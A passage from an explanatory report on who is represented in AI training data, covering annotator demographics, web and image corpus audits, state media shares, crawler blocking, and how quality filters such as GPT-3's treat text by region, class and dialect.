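| Black | 9% | 11% |
| Hispanic | 8% | 12% |
| Asian | 9% | 3% |
| Weekly hours on the web | 24 | 14.7 |
| Use Reddit | 73% | 12% |
| Use Twitter | 65% | 27% |
| Use Facebook | 84% | 80% |

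The workers were better educated than the panel but had lower incomes, so calling them an elite would be misleading. The education gap between the workers and American adults overall is probably wider than this comparison shows, because the panel was also better educated than the country. In the 2021 vaccine research, 39 percent of American adults had no more than a high-school education, compared with 26 percent of this panel.

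The largest difference was in Reddit use. After Shaw and Hargittai adjusted for age, education, income, skill, time online and other characteristics, the workers still had almost 11 times the odds of using Reddit and 3 times the odds of using Twitter. They were also more likely to take part in forums and question-and-answer sites. The difference in posting videos, 55 percent against 39 percent, disappeared after adjustment.

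A company could therefore recruit labellers who match the public by age, race and education and still end up with mostly Reddit users. This would hardly affect which photos they mark as containing a bicycle, but it might affect whether they judge a joke offensive or which of two answers they find more helpful. The effect might matter more if the model's developers had already used Reddit upvotes to choose its training text.

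These figures describe Americans on one marketplace in 2016, so they can't represent the people who rate chatbot answers today. The 28 annotators Peking University hired for PKU-SafeRLHF and the experienced professionals who worked on GPT-6 Astra were recruited quite differently. A group as small as 28 can also differ from the public by chance, even if the selection is unbiased. If 28 people were drawn at random from a public evenly split over which of two answers was better, the usual margin of error would be about 19 percentage points, so a clear majority among them could easily be due to chance. Collecting more ratings from the same 28 people would not reduce that error.

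## Audits of where training text and images come from

A company that hires labellers can ask about their age, income and education, but a crawler that records a page's address, text and date of capture rarely records who wrote it. Gururangan and colleagues give this as one reason it is hard to describe everyone whose writing is in a corpus. Researchers sometimes get closer to individual writers by using pages on which people describe themselves, as in the AboutMe data set, or by counting features of particular dialects, but most audits use less direct clues.

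| Clue | What it can show | What it leaves open about the writer's SES |
|---|---|---|
| Web domain | The publisher, such as a newspaper, a shop or a blogging platform | Each writer's income and education |
| Country ending, such as .br for Brazil | Usually the site owner's country | The writer's position within that country |
| Language | Which readers the text can serve | Whether the writer is rich or poor |
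| Spelling and date formats | Which national conventions the text follows | Class, since rich and poor writers share most of these conventions |
| Place name in a caption | The probable location of the picture | Who took the picture or wrote the caption |

Ines and Colin live in the same place, so only the domain is likely to distinguish them. Auditors can compare rich countries with poor ones, but a page from a poor country may come from one of its richest residents, who are the most likely to be online.

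### A corpus chosen on Reddit

OpenAI trained GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts. That corpus is unavailable, so Gururangan and colleagues examined OpenWebText, an open replica. Its pages come from 311,000 domains, but 1 percent of these, about 3,100, supply 75 percent of the documents. The BBC and the Guardian supply 1.5 percent each. Nine of the ten largest domains belong to British, American or Canadian news organizations.

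Text from a news domain was probably written by a professional, but not necessarily a rich one. The median salary for American reporters, news analysts and journalists was $35,950 in 2020. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that financial hardship keeps people out of the profession, in which case journalists may come from wealthier families than their pay suggests. Blogging platforms such as Tumblr and Blogspot are also among the most common domains. Each contains the work of many people, so 1 percent of domains can represent much more than 1 percent of writers.

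Common Crawl appears to be much less concentrated than OpenWebText. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ranked its domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the domains that link to a site. In August 2026, the 99 percent of domains with the lowest scores held 70.5 percent of the pages with at least 500 characters of text. The comparison with OpenWebText is rough because Gururangan and colleagues ranked domains by number of documents, not by links. But Common Crawl does include many small sites, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists Blogspot, Wikipedia, eBay and the European Union's europa.eu among the crawl's most frequent domains in December 2025.

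Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24 percent of these pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. The share was 27.5 percent on the least connected sites and 11.6 percent on the most central ones. The researchers used two detection programs and corrected for their errors, partly by checking how often the programs flagged pages from before 2022. The estimate combines pages that a model wrote with pages that a person wrote and a model revised. Both kinds make these sites weaker evidence of how their owners write.

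### Languages and countries

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares each language's share of pages in Common Crawl with its share of speakers. English accounted for 42.1 percent of pages and 18.5 percent of speakers, while Arabic accounted for 0.7 percent of pages and 4.1 percent of speakers. English's share of pages was therefore 2.3 times its share of speakers, and Arabic's was about a sixth.

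Other counts give different figures for English. It makes up about 37 percent of the 1.36 billion articles in *Infini-News* (2026), a processed version of Common Crawl's separate news archive. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that English was the main language of half of the million most visited websites. *MECILDI V1 First Run on Tranco Series* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages online, gives only 22 percent for pages on another list of a million popular sites, because it counts every language version of multilingual sites. Common Crawl often misses the non-English versions, so a corpus built from it can contain a larger share of English than the web does.

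Many researchers use two filtered versions of Common Crawl, FineWeb for English and FineWeb-2 for other languages. FineWeb-2 has more than 4 billion documents. Russian accounts for 13.3 percent of them, French for 7 percent, and all African languages together for less than 0.5 percent, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026). Afrikaans has more documents than Swahili, although far fewer people speak it, so the number of speakers can't explain how the languages rank.

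Country endings give a rough map of the crawl. In early 2026, Common Crawl could assign about 45 percent of its pages to a continent this way:

| Continent of the country ending | Share of all pages |
|---|---|
| Europe | 29.7% |
| Asia | 8.9% |
| South America | 3.0% |
| North America | 1.6% |
| Oceania | 1.5% |
| Africa | 0.6% |

Another 45 percent of pages have addresses ending in .com or .net and could come from anywhere. This can make the map misleading. North America's share looks tiny because American sites mostly use these endings. African sites use them too, so Africa's true share is probably higher than 0.6 percent, but nothing in the table suggests it is close to the continent's share of the world's population, which is nearly a fifth.

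Common Crawl has tried to widen its coverage. Vaughan, an engineer there, reports that 67 volunteers have helped add over 4,700 addresses in languages other than English to the list from which its crawler starts. For comparison, its April archive covers 43.2 million hosts (Common Crawl, 2026). Each new address can lead the crawler to many others, so the additions may widen coverage by far more than 4,700 addresses.

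### When governments supply the text

In some languages, a few institutions write much of the text that developers can collect. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2 for state media, meaning news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They took the outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control. They used a language model to find the outlets' web addresses, checked the addresses by hand, and extracted every matching page. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million after removing copies repeated across crawls.

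Li and colleagues divided the outlets into independent ones, such as the BBC, and ones whose content the state controls, such as Russia's RT. Among state media pages in English, the controlled share rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. This sounds as if state propaganda had flooded the corpus, but state media as a whole became rarer:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
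| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

The last two rows are the total multiplied by each group's share. Controlled outlets gained little between the two years, while independent ones almost disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute a 2016 rise in the controlled share to a doubling of controlled pages, and the sharp rise after mid-2024 to publishers opting out of web crawlers.

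The exact percentages also depend on which year's ratings are used. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and these newly classify the American government's international broadcasters as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share rises from 33 to 82 percent.

State media supply a much larger share of pages in languages with little other text. In FineWeb-2, they supply 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages, 8.3 percent of the Turkmen pages and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian pages. Controlled outlets account for more than half of the state media pages in Uyghur and Belarusian. In Māori and Scottish Gaelic, all of the state media pages come from independent public broadcasters, and they make up 6.8 and 6.4 percent of all pages in those languages. State media supply only 1.0 percent of the Russian pages and 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages, because those languages have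 so much other text.

A writer's socioeconomic status explains little about articles written for an institution. A state broadcaster, for example, chooses its journalists' topics and style, and sometimes the opinions they express. Institutions can also partly make up for unequal participation. A public broadcaster that pays people to write in Scottish Gaelic adds Gaelic text to the corpus even if few Gaelic speakers keep a blog.

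### Pictures of everyday objects

Models that generate images learn from pictures paired with captions. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) uses the captions to estimate which countries the pictures show. It covers three data sets with English captions: Re-LAION2B-en and DataComp1B, which both come from Common Crawl, and Conceptual Captions 12M (CC12M), which Google collected with its own crawlers.

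Basu and colleagues chose 20 common objects and places, including houses, kitchens, toilets, cars, roads, beaches, wedding dresses and flags, and sampled up to a million captions containing each word. A language model picked out any place names in the captions. The program looked up similar names in GeoNames, a database of places, and the model used the results to choose a country. This step helps with names such as Cambridge, which is in both Britain and the United States. A separate classifier removed pictures that didn't show the object or place. On 5,000 captions that the team had labelled, the method had a precision of 91 percent and a recall of 93 percent, so it made few false assignments and missed few real ones.

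The United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48.0 percent of the captions with an identifiable country. African countries accounted for 3.8 percent and South American countries for 1.8 percent. In Re-LAION2B-en, 15 countries supplied 77.2 percent, and 12 of the top 15 were the same in all three data sets.

Basu and colleagues compared Re-LAION2B-en with real-world statistics for eight of the objects, because an unequal distribution can be accurate. A landlocked country, for example, should have few captions about beaches. They called a country underrepresented if its share of the captions was less than two thirds of its real share, and overrepresented if it was at least one and a half times as large. On average, 34 percent of countries were underrepresented and 32 percent were overrepresented, but for houses 47.5 percent were underrepresented. The United States was consistently overrepresented,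 while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented.

Countries with more pictures didn't always have more varied ones. Norway appeared more often than Mexico, but its pictures were less diverse and mostly showed mountains, scenery and bridges. Across countries, the rank correlation between the number of pictures and their variety was 0.54.

### Money, access and English

Across the three data sets, the correlation between a country's number of captions and its gross domestic product (GDP), the total size of its economy, was 0.82. Other national characteristics had much weaker correlations in the two data sets for which Basu and colleagues give a full comparison:

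| National characteristic | Re-LAION2B-en | DataComp1B |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Number of internet users | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Population | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| GDP per person | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The number of internet users in a country predicts how many captioned pictures it has much less well than GDP does, which suggests that internet access is not the main explanation. In DataComp1B, even a country's land area has a stronger correlation than its number of internet users, at 0.43, perhaps because several of the 20 subjects are landscapes.

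One possible reason is that businesses write many of the captions. Captions in the study advertise a detached house for sale in Rochester, a car for hire with a driver in Vadodara, and a four-bedroom house to rent in Ntinda. A large economy has more property listings, hotels and shops to advertise, regardless of how many of its residents post online. This would fit the strong correlation with GDP, but Basu and colleagues didn't measure how many captions were advertisements.

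Another explanation is that the captions are in English, and a country can have hundreds of millions of internet users who seldom write in English. South America's share rises from 1.8 percent in English captions to 26.4 percent in Spanish ones. Language therefore seems to explain much of the continent's underrepresentation, and shares calculated across all languages might track the number of users more closely.

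These results weaken the case that access alone explains the differences between countries, but access may still be necessary, since few people can upload pictures from a country where most people are offline. The correlations also don't control for other characteristics, and they compare countries, not people. Basu and colleagues conclude that "wealthier countries tend to appear more frequently", but the weak correlation with GDP per person suggests that the size of an economy matters more than the wealth of the people in it. The study doesn't show whether richer people within a country supply more of its pictures.

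### What captions leave out

Between 55 and 58 percent of the English captions in each data set had no identifiable location. The three leading countries' 48.0 percent share counts only captions with a location, so it equals about 21 percent of all captions. Their actual share could range from about 21 percent, if none of the captions without a location came from those countries, to about 78 percent, if all of them did.

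The captions with locations may also be unusual. In Re-LAION2B-en, 85 percent of living-room captions lacked a location, compared with 13 percent of island captions. People tend to name a place when they expect it to matter to the reader. An American might caption a picture "our new kitchen", while a tourist would write "a kitchen in Morocco". An audit that relies on these locations could therefore miss many American pictures, or many pictures from anywhere that people take at home for their friends.

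Even a correct location doesn't show who contributed the image. A British tourist's photograph of a Zimbabwean road counts towards Zimbabwe. The caption "Wooden Framed HOME American Flag" suggests the United States, although the seller and the flag could be anywhere. Basu and colleagues considered using the images instead of the captions to determine location, but the image-only programs they tested were much less accurate.

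### The data used to test models

Developers use benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks, to measure how well a model performs. If the benchmarks have the same gaps as the training data, a high score doesn't show that a model works well for the people missing from both.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, audited 11 text benchmarks and five collections of images and text. They searched the text benchmarks for spellings, dates, times and units that follow American or other valid conventions. The American share of matches ranged from 62.4 percent in a medical benchmark to 94.4 percent in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Their paper *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) covers six training corpora.

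Fewer than 8 percent of TruthfulQA's items contained any of the conventions, so its figure is less dramatic than it looks. When Nayeem and Rafiei left out spelling, American conventions remained in the majority in eight of the 11 benchmarks. In ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, their share fell to 22.5 percent.

A convention affects a score only if the scoring program rejects the alternatives. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers from DROP, a reading test, and changed only the spelling or the date or time format. The share that DROP's official program accepted as exact matches fell from 100 to 33.3 percent. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 36 to 92 points. TruthfulQA's scoring still accepted 97 percent by two of its three measures. The experiment tested scoring programs, not models, so it doesn't show how often a real model loses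 marks this way.

Nayeem and Rafiei matched captions in the image collections against a fixed list of countries, nationalities, capitals and selected cities. The top three countries had between 26.8 and 37.6 percent of the matches, compared with 48.0 percent in Basu and colleagues' study. Both studies examined CC12M, but Basu and colleagues found the United States and Britain at the top, while Nayeem and Rafiei found Iceland first, just ahead of the United States.

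Part of the difference may come from the captions, since Basu and colleagues looked only at those containing one of their 20 objects. The fixed list of place names would also miss many small American and British towns that a language model can recognize. The relationship with GDP held up much better. GDP had an average rank correlation of 0.78 with the number of matches, and predicted it better than population, GDP per person, internet use or tourist arrivals did.

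### Blocked crawlers and paid licences

Website owners also affect whose writing developers can collect. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites. Of these sites, 10.6 percent blocked OpenAI's GPTBot entirely and 9.5 percent blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Among the thousand most visited, 25.2 percent blocked GPTBot.

News outlets were more likely than most sites to block GPTBot. Of 3,668 outlets, 34.2 percent blocked it. The share was 55.4 percent among outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rated high for factual reporting and 3.7 percent among those it rated low. Of politically neutral outlets, 58.0 percent blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6 percent of left-leaning outlets and 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones.

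FineWeb changed as one would expect from this pattern. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of its tokens from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent. The share from websites that mostly Democrats or mostly Republicans had shared on Twitter rose from 27.7 to 31.0 percent. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused this rise. Its size is also uncertain, because they give much larger increases elsewhere in their article. They found no decline in FineWeb's educational quality, as scored by an automatic classifier.

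Blocking AI crawlers mainly removes professional writing from training data, which could leave small websites with a larger share of what remains. But small sites also have the most AI-generated text, so the share written by their owners may not grow as much.

Robots.txt files show only some of the restrictions on crawling. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that terms of service restrict crawling for 45 percent of C4, an older corpus from Common Crawl, while only 5 percent is fully blocked.

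A paid licence can give one developer access to a site that blocks others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked its competitors'. Reddit made deals in 2024 that give Google and OpenAI access to its users' posts. Because educated people are much more likely to use Reddit, these deals may give the two companies' models more text from educated people. Outsiders can't check this, because an audit of Common Crawl doesn't cover what a company has licensed privately.

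Developers can avoid most of these restrictions by using text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. Langlais and colleagues collected about 2 trillion tokens of it, mostly from governments, libraries, scientific publishers and shared computer code. This collection has little in common with an ordinary web crawl, and when they checked FineWeb's thousand largest domains, less than 2 percent of the pages overlapped. Many of the books and newspapers date from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when far fewer people could read and write, let alone publish. Such a corpus would include Colin's articles only if he had given them an open licence.

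## Tests of whose text the filters remove

A finished corpus has no record of the pages its developers discarded. So to learn whose text a quality filter removes, researchers run it on documents of known origin, such as school newspapers or websites whose owners describe themselves.

### How GPT-3's filter works

Several of these tests use copies of the filter that OpenAI built for GPT-3, a classifier that learns from examples to sort documents into two groups. OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages as positive examples and pages from raw Common Crawl as negative ones, without rating individual documents for quality. The classifier learns a weight for each word, which is positive if the word is more typical of the positive examples and negative if it is more typical of the crawl. It combines the weights of the words in a new document into a score between 0 and 1 for how closely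 the document resembles the positive examples.

The filter has no fixed cutoff. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes how it draws a random number for each document from a Pareto distribution, in which most numbers are small and a few are large. It keeps the document if the number is larger than 1 minus the score. The chance that such a number exceeds x is (1 + x)^(−α), where α sets how strict the filter is. OpenAI chose α = 9, so the chance of keeping a document with score s is:

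P(kept) = (2 − s)^(−9)

| Score | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.20 | 0.5% |
| 0.33 | 1.0% |
| 0.50 | 2.6% |
| 0.80 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 64% |
| 1 | 100% |

OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring documents, but also some that looked different from the favoured sources.

Other developers used the same rule with different settings to build *The Pile* (2021), a public corpus. They used only Reddit-linked pages as positive examples. Their filter kept 59 percent of the crawl at α = 1, 24 percent at α = 3 and 6 percent at α = 9. They chose α = 3 because it gave them the amount of text they needed.

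### High-school newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and used it to score 910,000 articles that newspapers at 1,410 American high schools published between 2010 and 2019. They used each school's address to link its newspaper to census data about the area. They then averaged the scores of each school's articles and ran a regression on 968 schools to relate the averages to characteristics of the schools and their surroundings.

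| Characteristic | Coefficient | Meaning, with the others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Rural share of the county's population | −0.069 | A fully rural county goes with a score 6.9 points lower than a fully urban one |
| Share of adults with a college degree | 0.059 | A share 17 percentage points higher goes with 1 more point |
| Median home value (each doubling) | 0.010 | Homes worth twice as much go with 1 more point |

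Larger schools and public schools also scored slightly higher. Together, the eight characteristics in the regression accounted for 14 percent of the variation in the schools' averages (R² = 0.14).

The sample included only schools that used the same website template and had enough articles online to collect, so it was not random. The data on home values and degrees describe the neighbourhood rather than the student who wrote the article, and that student might be the richest in a poor area.

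The topic of a student's article affected its score more than where the student lived. In a separate regression on 10,000 opinion articles, a piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and a piece about sport scored 25 points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and each doubling of an article's length raised it by about 9 points.

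The school regression doesn't control for an article's topic or length. Newspapers in wealthy areas may therefore score higher partly because their students write longer articles or more about politics. The filter would still remove more text from poorer areas, but a developer could then narrow the gap by comparing articles only with others of similar length and topic.

Gururangan and colleagues also checked whether the filter's scores matched other measures of quality. They scored about 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference. The filter's scores for 12,100 English exam essays had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The scores depended far more on the essay question, and essays about advertising scored much higher than essays about travelling in a group. Prize-winning poems and plays scored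 lower than fan fiction. These results mean that a low score is poor evidence that a text is bad, though OpenAI never meant the filter to check facts or judge poetry.

### What a 13-point difference would do

Take two schools that differ greatly in all three of the characteristics in the table. One is in a fully rural county, in an area where 10 percent of adults have a degree and the median home is worth $100,000. The other is in a fully urban county, in an area where 60 percent have a degree and the median home is worth $800,000, which is three doublings. The coefficients predict this difference in their average scores:

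6.9 + (0.50 × 5.9) + (3 × 1.0) = 12.9 points

Suppose every article from the rural school scores 0.20 and every article from the urban school scores 0.33. The GPT-3 filter would keep 0.5 percent of the rural school's articles and 1.0 percent of the urban school's. Its random rule turns a fairly small difference in scores into a twofold difference in the share kept. With α = 3, as in *The Pile*, the filter would keep 17 and 21 percent respectively, so the gap depends heavily on how strict the filter is.

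Few pairs of schools differ this much. If two schools were alike except that homes near one were worth twice as much, that school's score would be 0.21 instead of 0.20, and the filter would keep only about 5 percent more of its articles.

The share of a school's articles that the filter keeps also depends on how their scores are spread around the average. Suppose the rural school averages 0.20 because 80 percent of its articles score 0.05 and 20 percent score 0.80. The filter would keep 4.1 percent of them, almost all from the high-scoring group. That is four times the share it would keep from an urban school whose articles all scored 0.33. If the urban school's articles also scored either 0.05 or 0.80, in proportions that averaged 0.33, the filter would keep 7.4 percent of them, again more than from the rural school. Calculating the real gap therefore requires the score of every article.

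### Websites whose owners describe themselves

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested filters on a much wider range of writers. They found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with a page about the owner, and paired each with another page from the same site. Software identified where the owners were and used sentences such as "I am a designer" to identify what individual owners did. About three quarters of the sites belonged to organizations.

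Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters on the paired pages. Five, including a copy of GPT-3's filter, score text by its resemblance to a reference collection such as Wikipedia. Another is a set of rules written for the language model Gopher, which reject pages for faults such as repetition or too few common words. The other four detect whether a page is in English. For most of the filters that give scores, the researchers compared a strict version, which keeps only the top 10 percent of pages, with a lenient one, which removes only the bottom 10 percent.

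The strict version of the GPT-3 filter kept 38 percent of pages from the sites of news correspondents, 37 percent from game developers and 34 percent from historians. The lenient version removed 33 percent of pages from home inspectors and 23 percent from estate agents. If occupation made no difference, each figure would be about 10 percent.

The choice of reference collection affected whose pages the filter kept. A filter trained on Wikipedia alone favoured sopranos, conductors and composers, whose work Wikipedia covers well, and more often removed pages by wedding planners and dental assistants. The Gopher rules removed 42 percent of jewellery designers' pages but only 16 percent of counsellors'. Many of the pages the filters rejected had little text besides product names and probably relied on pictures.

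Pages by people in less prestigious occupations got slightly lower scores from all five filters that use a reference collection. The occupations that lost most don't form a single class, and they include some that are not obviously poor, such as estate agents. In a regression that also included length, continent and whether the owner was an individual, many topics had stronger effects than the other characteristics. Nearly all of the filters favoured individuals over organizations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organizations can afford editors. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 25.9 percent of individuals' pages and 28.3 percent of organizations'.

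Some regional gaps were small too. The Gopher rules removed 26 percent of pages from Northern Europe and 31 percent from Eastern Asia. But one of the English detectors was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Such programs sometimes misclassify the names of foreign people, places and products as another language. Other pages mix languages, like the few lines that Ines might put on a web page, and a detector designed for pages in a single language can reject the English along with the rest.

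Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's GDP and its filter scores. In the audit of image captions, by contrast, GDP correlated strongly with the number of captions a country had. For English pages, much of the gap between large and small economies may therefore arise before any filter runs. The study by Lucy and colleagues leaves out people who have no website, and it started with pages that one detector had already judged likely to be English, so it can't show how filters would treat people missing from that collection.

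### African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. Many but not all African Americans use it, as do some other people. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched for it in 12 public training corpora, using a classifier trained on tweets.

| Corpus | Share of documents classified as African American Language |
|---|---|
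| RedPajama-v2, which has little filtering | 0.18% |
| C4 before its blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 after its blocklist | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb | 0.0009% |

The blocklist for C4 removes pages that contain certain words, many of them sexual. It removed about 8 percent of all documents but 37 percent of those that a classifier labelled as African American Language.

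Deas and colleagues call the variety underrepresented compared with the American population. Its shares are tiny, but people who speak it at home may write a blog or a job application in mainstream English, so these shares do not measure what proportion of the writers are African American.

The shares may also overstate how much everyday African American Language the corpora contain. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts that the classifier had picked out. They found features of African American Language in 45 percent of the texts classified with 50 to 60 percent confidence, but in only 23 percent of those classified with over 90 percent confidence. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

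Even the texts with real features were often not authentic. In the filtered version of C4, the readers thought that 51 percent of these texts were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a person, and others came from companies imitating the variety on social media. Song lyrics were also common, and about 12 percent of the documents that the classifier picked out from filtered C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. The readers rated about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but they agreed no more often than chance, so that figure is unreliable.

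Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, including newer ones that use a language model to rate each text. They gave the filters equal numbers of pages in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the 16 gave lower average scores to the African American Language pages. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so a preference for Wikipedia does not always disadvantage African American Language.

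Dialect may not explain the whole difference, for two reasons. The pages in African American Language were about a third shorter on average, and the older filters tend to give shorter pages lower scores. The researchers also chose pages that the classifier gave at least an 80 percent probability of being in African American Language, but the native speakers had found the variety in fewer than a third of such texts in C4, so some of the filters may have been rejecting misclassified text, such as lists of rappers' names.

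A second experiment used tweets, lyrics and transcripts of real conversations. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest. That is encouraging for everyday speech, but the experiment did not include mainstream English for comparison, and few such transcripts are on the web for a crawler to find.

### Why developers filter

Filtering removes junk such as spam and menus, and it can also produce a better model from less text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the developers of FineWeb-Edu had Llama 3, a language model, rate the educational value of sample pages. They then trained a small classifier to copy its ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3 out of 5. A model trained on these pages matched the score of one trained on a rival corpus on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, with almost ten times fewer training tokens.

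In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text in 21 languages. Keeping only the 10 percent of text rated highest by a classifier based on FineWeb-Edu's raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 38.5 to 41.4 percent. Most of the gain came from a few tests. The score rose by 10 points on English science questions but by less than half a point on a test of everyday common sense. An educational filter should help most with exam questions, and these benchmarks measure little of how well a model understands a dialect.

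Stricter filtering doesn't always help. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) compared models trained on equal amounts of Common Crawl text filtered with different values of α, which sets how strict the filter is. Lucy and colleagues summarize the result as showing that discarding too much text can make a model worse at its tasks.

The criterion used to choose training text also affects how well a model performs. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-3.5 compare pairs of texts by writing style, factual content, required expertise and educational value. They turned the comparisons into ratings and trained a model on text chosen by each criterion. Choosing by educational value worked best, giving about the same benefit as training for 50 percent longer on randomly chosen text. Choosing by polished writing style helped the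 model predict text but did not substantially improve its performance on tasks. Developers might therefore be able to stop penalizing unpolished writing with little loss in task performance.

Wettig and colleagues also got more consistent results when they gave highly rated documents a better chance of being selected than when they took only the highest rated. If GPT-3.5 preferred one document to another 73 percent of the time, their method made the preferred document about 1.6 times as likely as the other to be chosen next, so lower-rated text still had a real chance of being included.

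### What newer filters share with GPT-3's

Many current filters are stricter than that. Sabolčec and colleagues keep the top 10 percent of documents in each language, as does *DataComp-LM* (2024). *DataComp-LM* tried positive examples like GPT-3's but chose a mixture of instructions with answers and posts from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Other projects also use FineWeb-Edu and similar selections. *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, was trained partly on three of them.

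A strict cutoff magnifies small differences in scores. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but one group's average is half a standard deviation lower. If a cutoff keeps 10 percent of the higher-scoring group's documents, it keeps 3.7 percent of the other group's, a ratio of 2.7. A lenient cutoff that keeps 90 percent of the first group's documents keeps 78 percent of the second's, a ratio of 1.15. A fixed cutoff removes every document below it, whereas GPT-3's rule kept about one in 500 of even the lowest-scoring documents.

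Newer filters also give higher scores to text written in a style like Wikipedia's. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two Nvidia classifiers rose by about 0.4. Depending on the classifier, 5 to 7 percent of the pages went from failing to passing. Some of the increase may be deserved, because rewriting can make a page clearer. But the experiment suggests that people who can write like an encyclopedia have a better chance of getting the same facts into a corpus.

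Some developers explicitly select for correct language. The classifier for *Gaperon* (2025), a set of English and French models, learned from a model's ratings, whose criteria included grammatical correctness and whether the language suited its audience. These criteria might count against Ines's mixture of languages even if her advice about the wheel were perfect, depending on how the rating model applied them.

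The share of documents in African American Language in FineWeb-Edu, a filtered selection from FineWeb, is about a thirtieth of the share in FineWeb. An educational filter should remove lists of rappers' names and most song lyrics, so the drop overstates the loss of everyday writing. Finding out by how much would require reading a sample of what the filter removed.

Evidence about regions is more reassuring. Sabolčec and colleagues adapted FineWeb-Edu's English classifier to other languages and tested models trained on the text it selected for regional and cultural knowledge. These models did about as well as ones trained with a filter built from multilingual examples. On a test of regional knowledge, they also did slightly better than models trained on text filtered only by basic rules. These tests compare countries and languages, so they can't show whether a filter removes more text written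 by poorer people within one country. The newspaper experiment made comparisons within one country, but it tested only the GPT-3 filter.

Developers often run separate filters to remove hateful or sexual text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters found in them. The filters reduced harmful content but also made groups that are vulnerable to discrimination less visible in the data.

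A follow-up by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, looked at sentences that at least one of four such filters had flagged. A blocklist of sexual terms had flagged 77 percent of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 49 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary text, because every sentence had set off at least one filter. Two linguistics students who read 500 sentences would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged, though the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The study also counts the people a sentence mentions, who may have had no part in writing it.

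## Surveys and logs of who uses chatbots, and how

People who never publish a web page can still contribute training data by using a chatbot. How much text a group contributes this way depends on four averages:

text per person = share who use chatbots × conversations per user × words per conversation × share of those words the provider may train on

Surveys and logs give some evidence about the first three. The fourth depends on each provider's rules.

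### Which conversations providers may train on

OpenAI makes conversations from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans available for training by default, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. Users can switch this off, but only for new conversations. Anthropic trains on ordinary conversations with its chatbot Claude if the user allows it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. The policy that introduced this took effect in October 2025. Google trains on conversations with Gemini while the Keep Activity setting is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Microsoft trains on conversations with Copilot unless the user opts out or belongs to one of several excluded groups.

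| Provider | Personal conversations it may train on | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All, unless the user opts out | No training by default on business, education, healthcare or API accounts |
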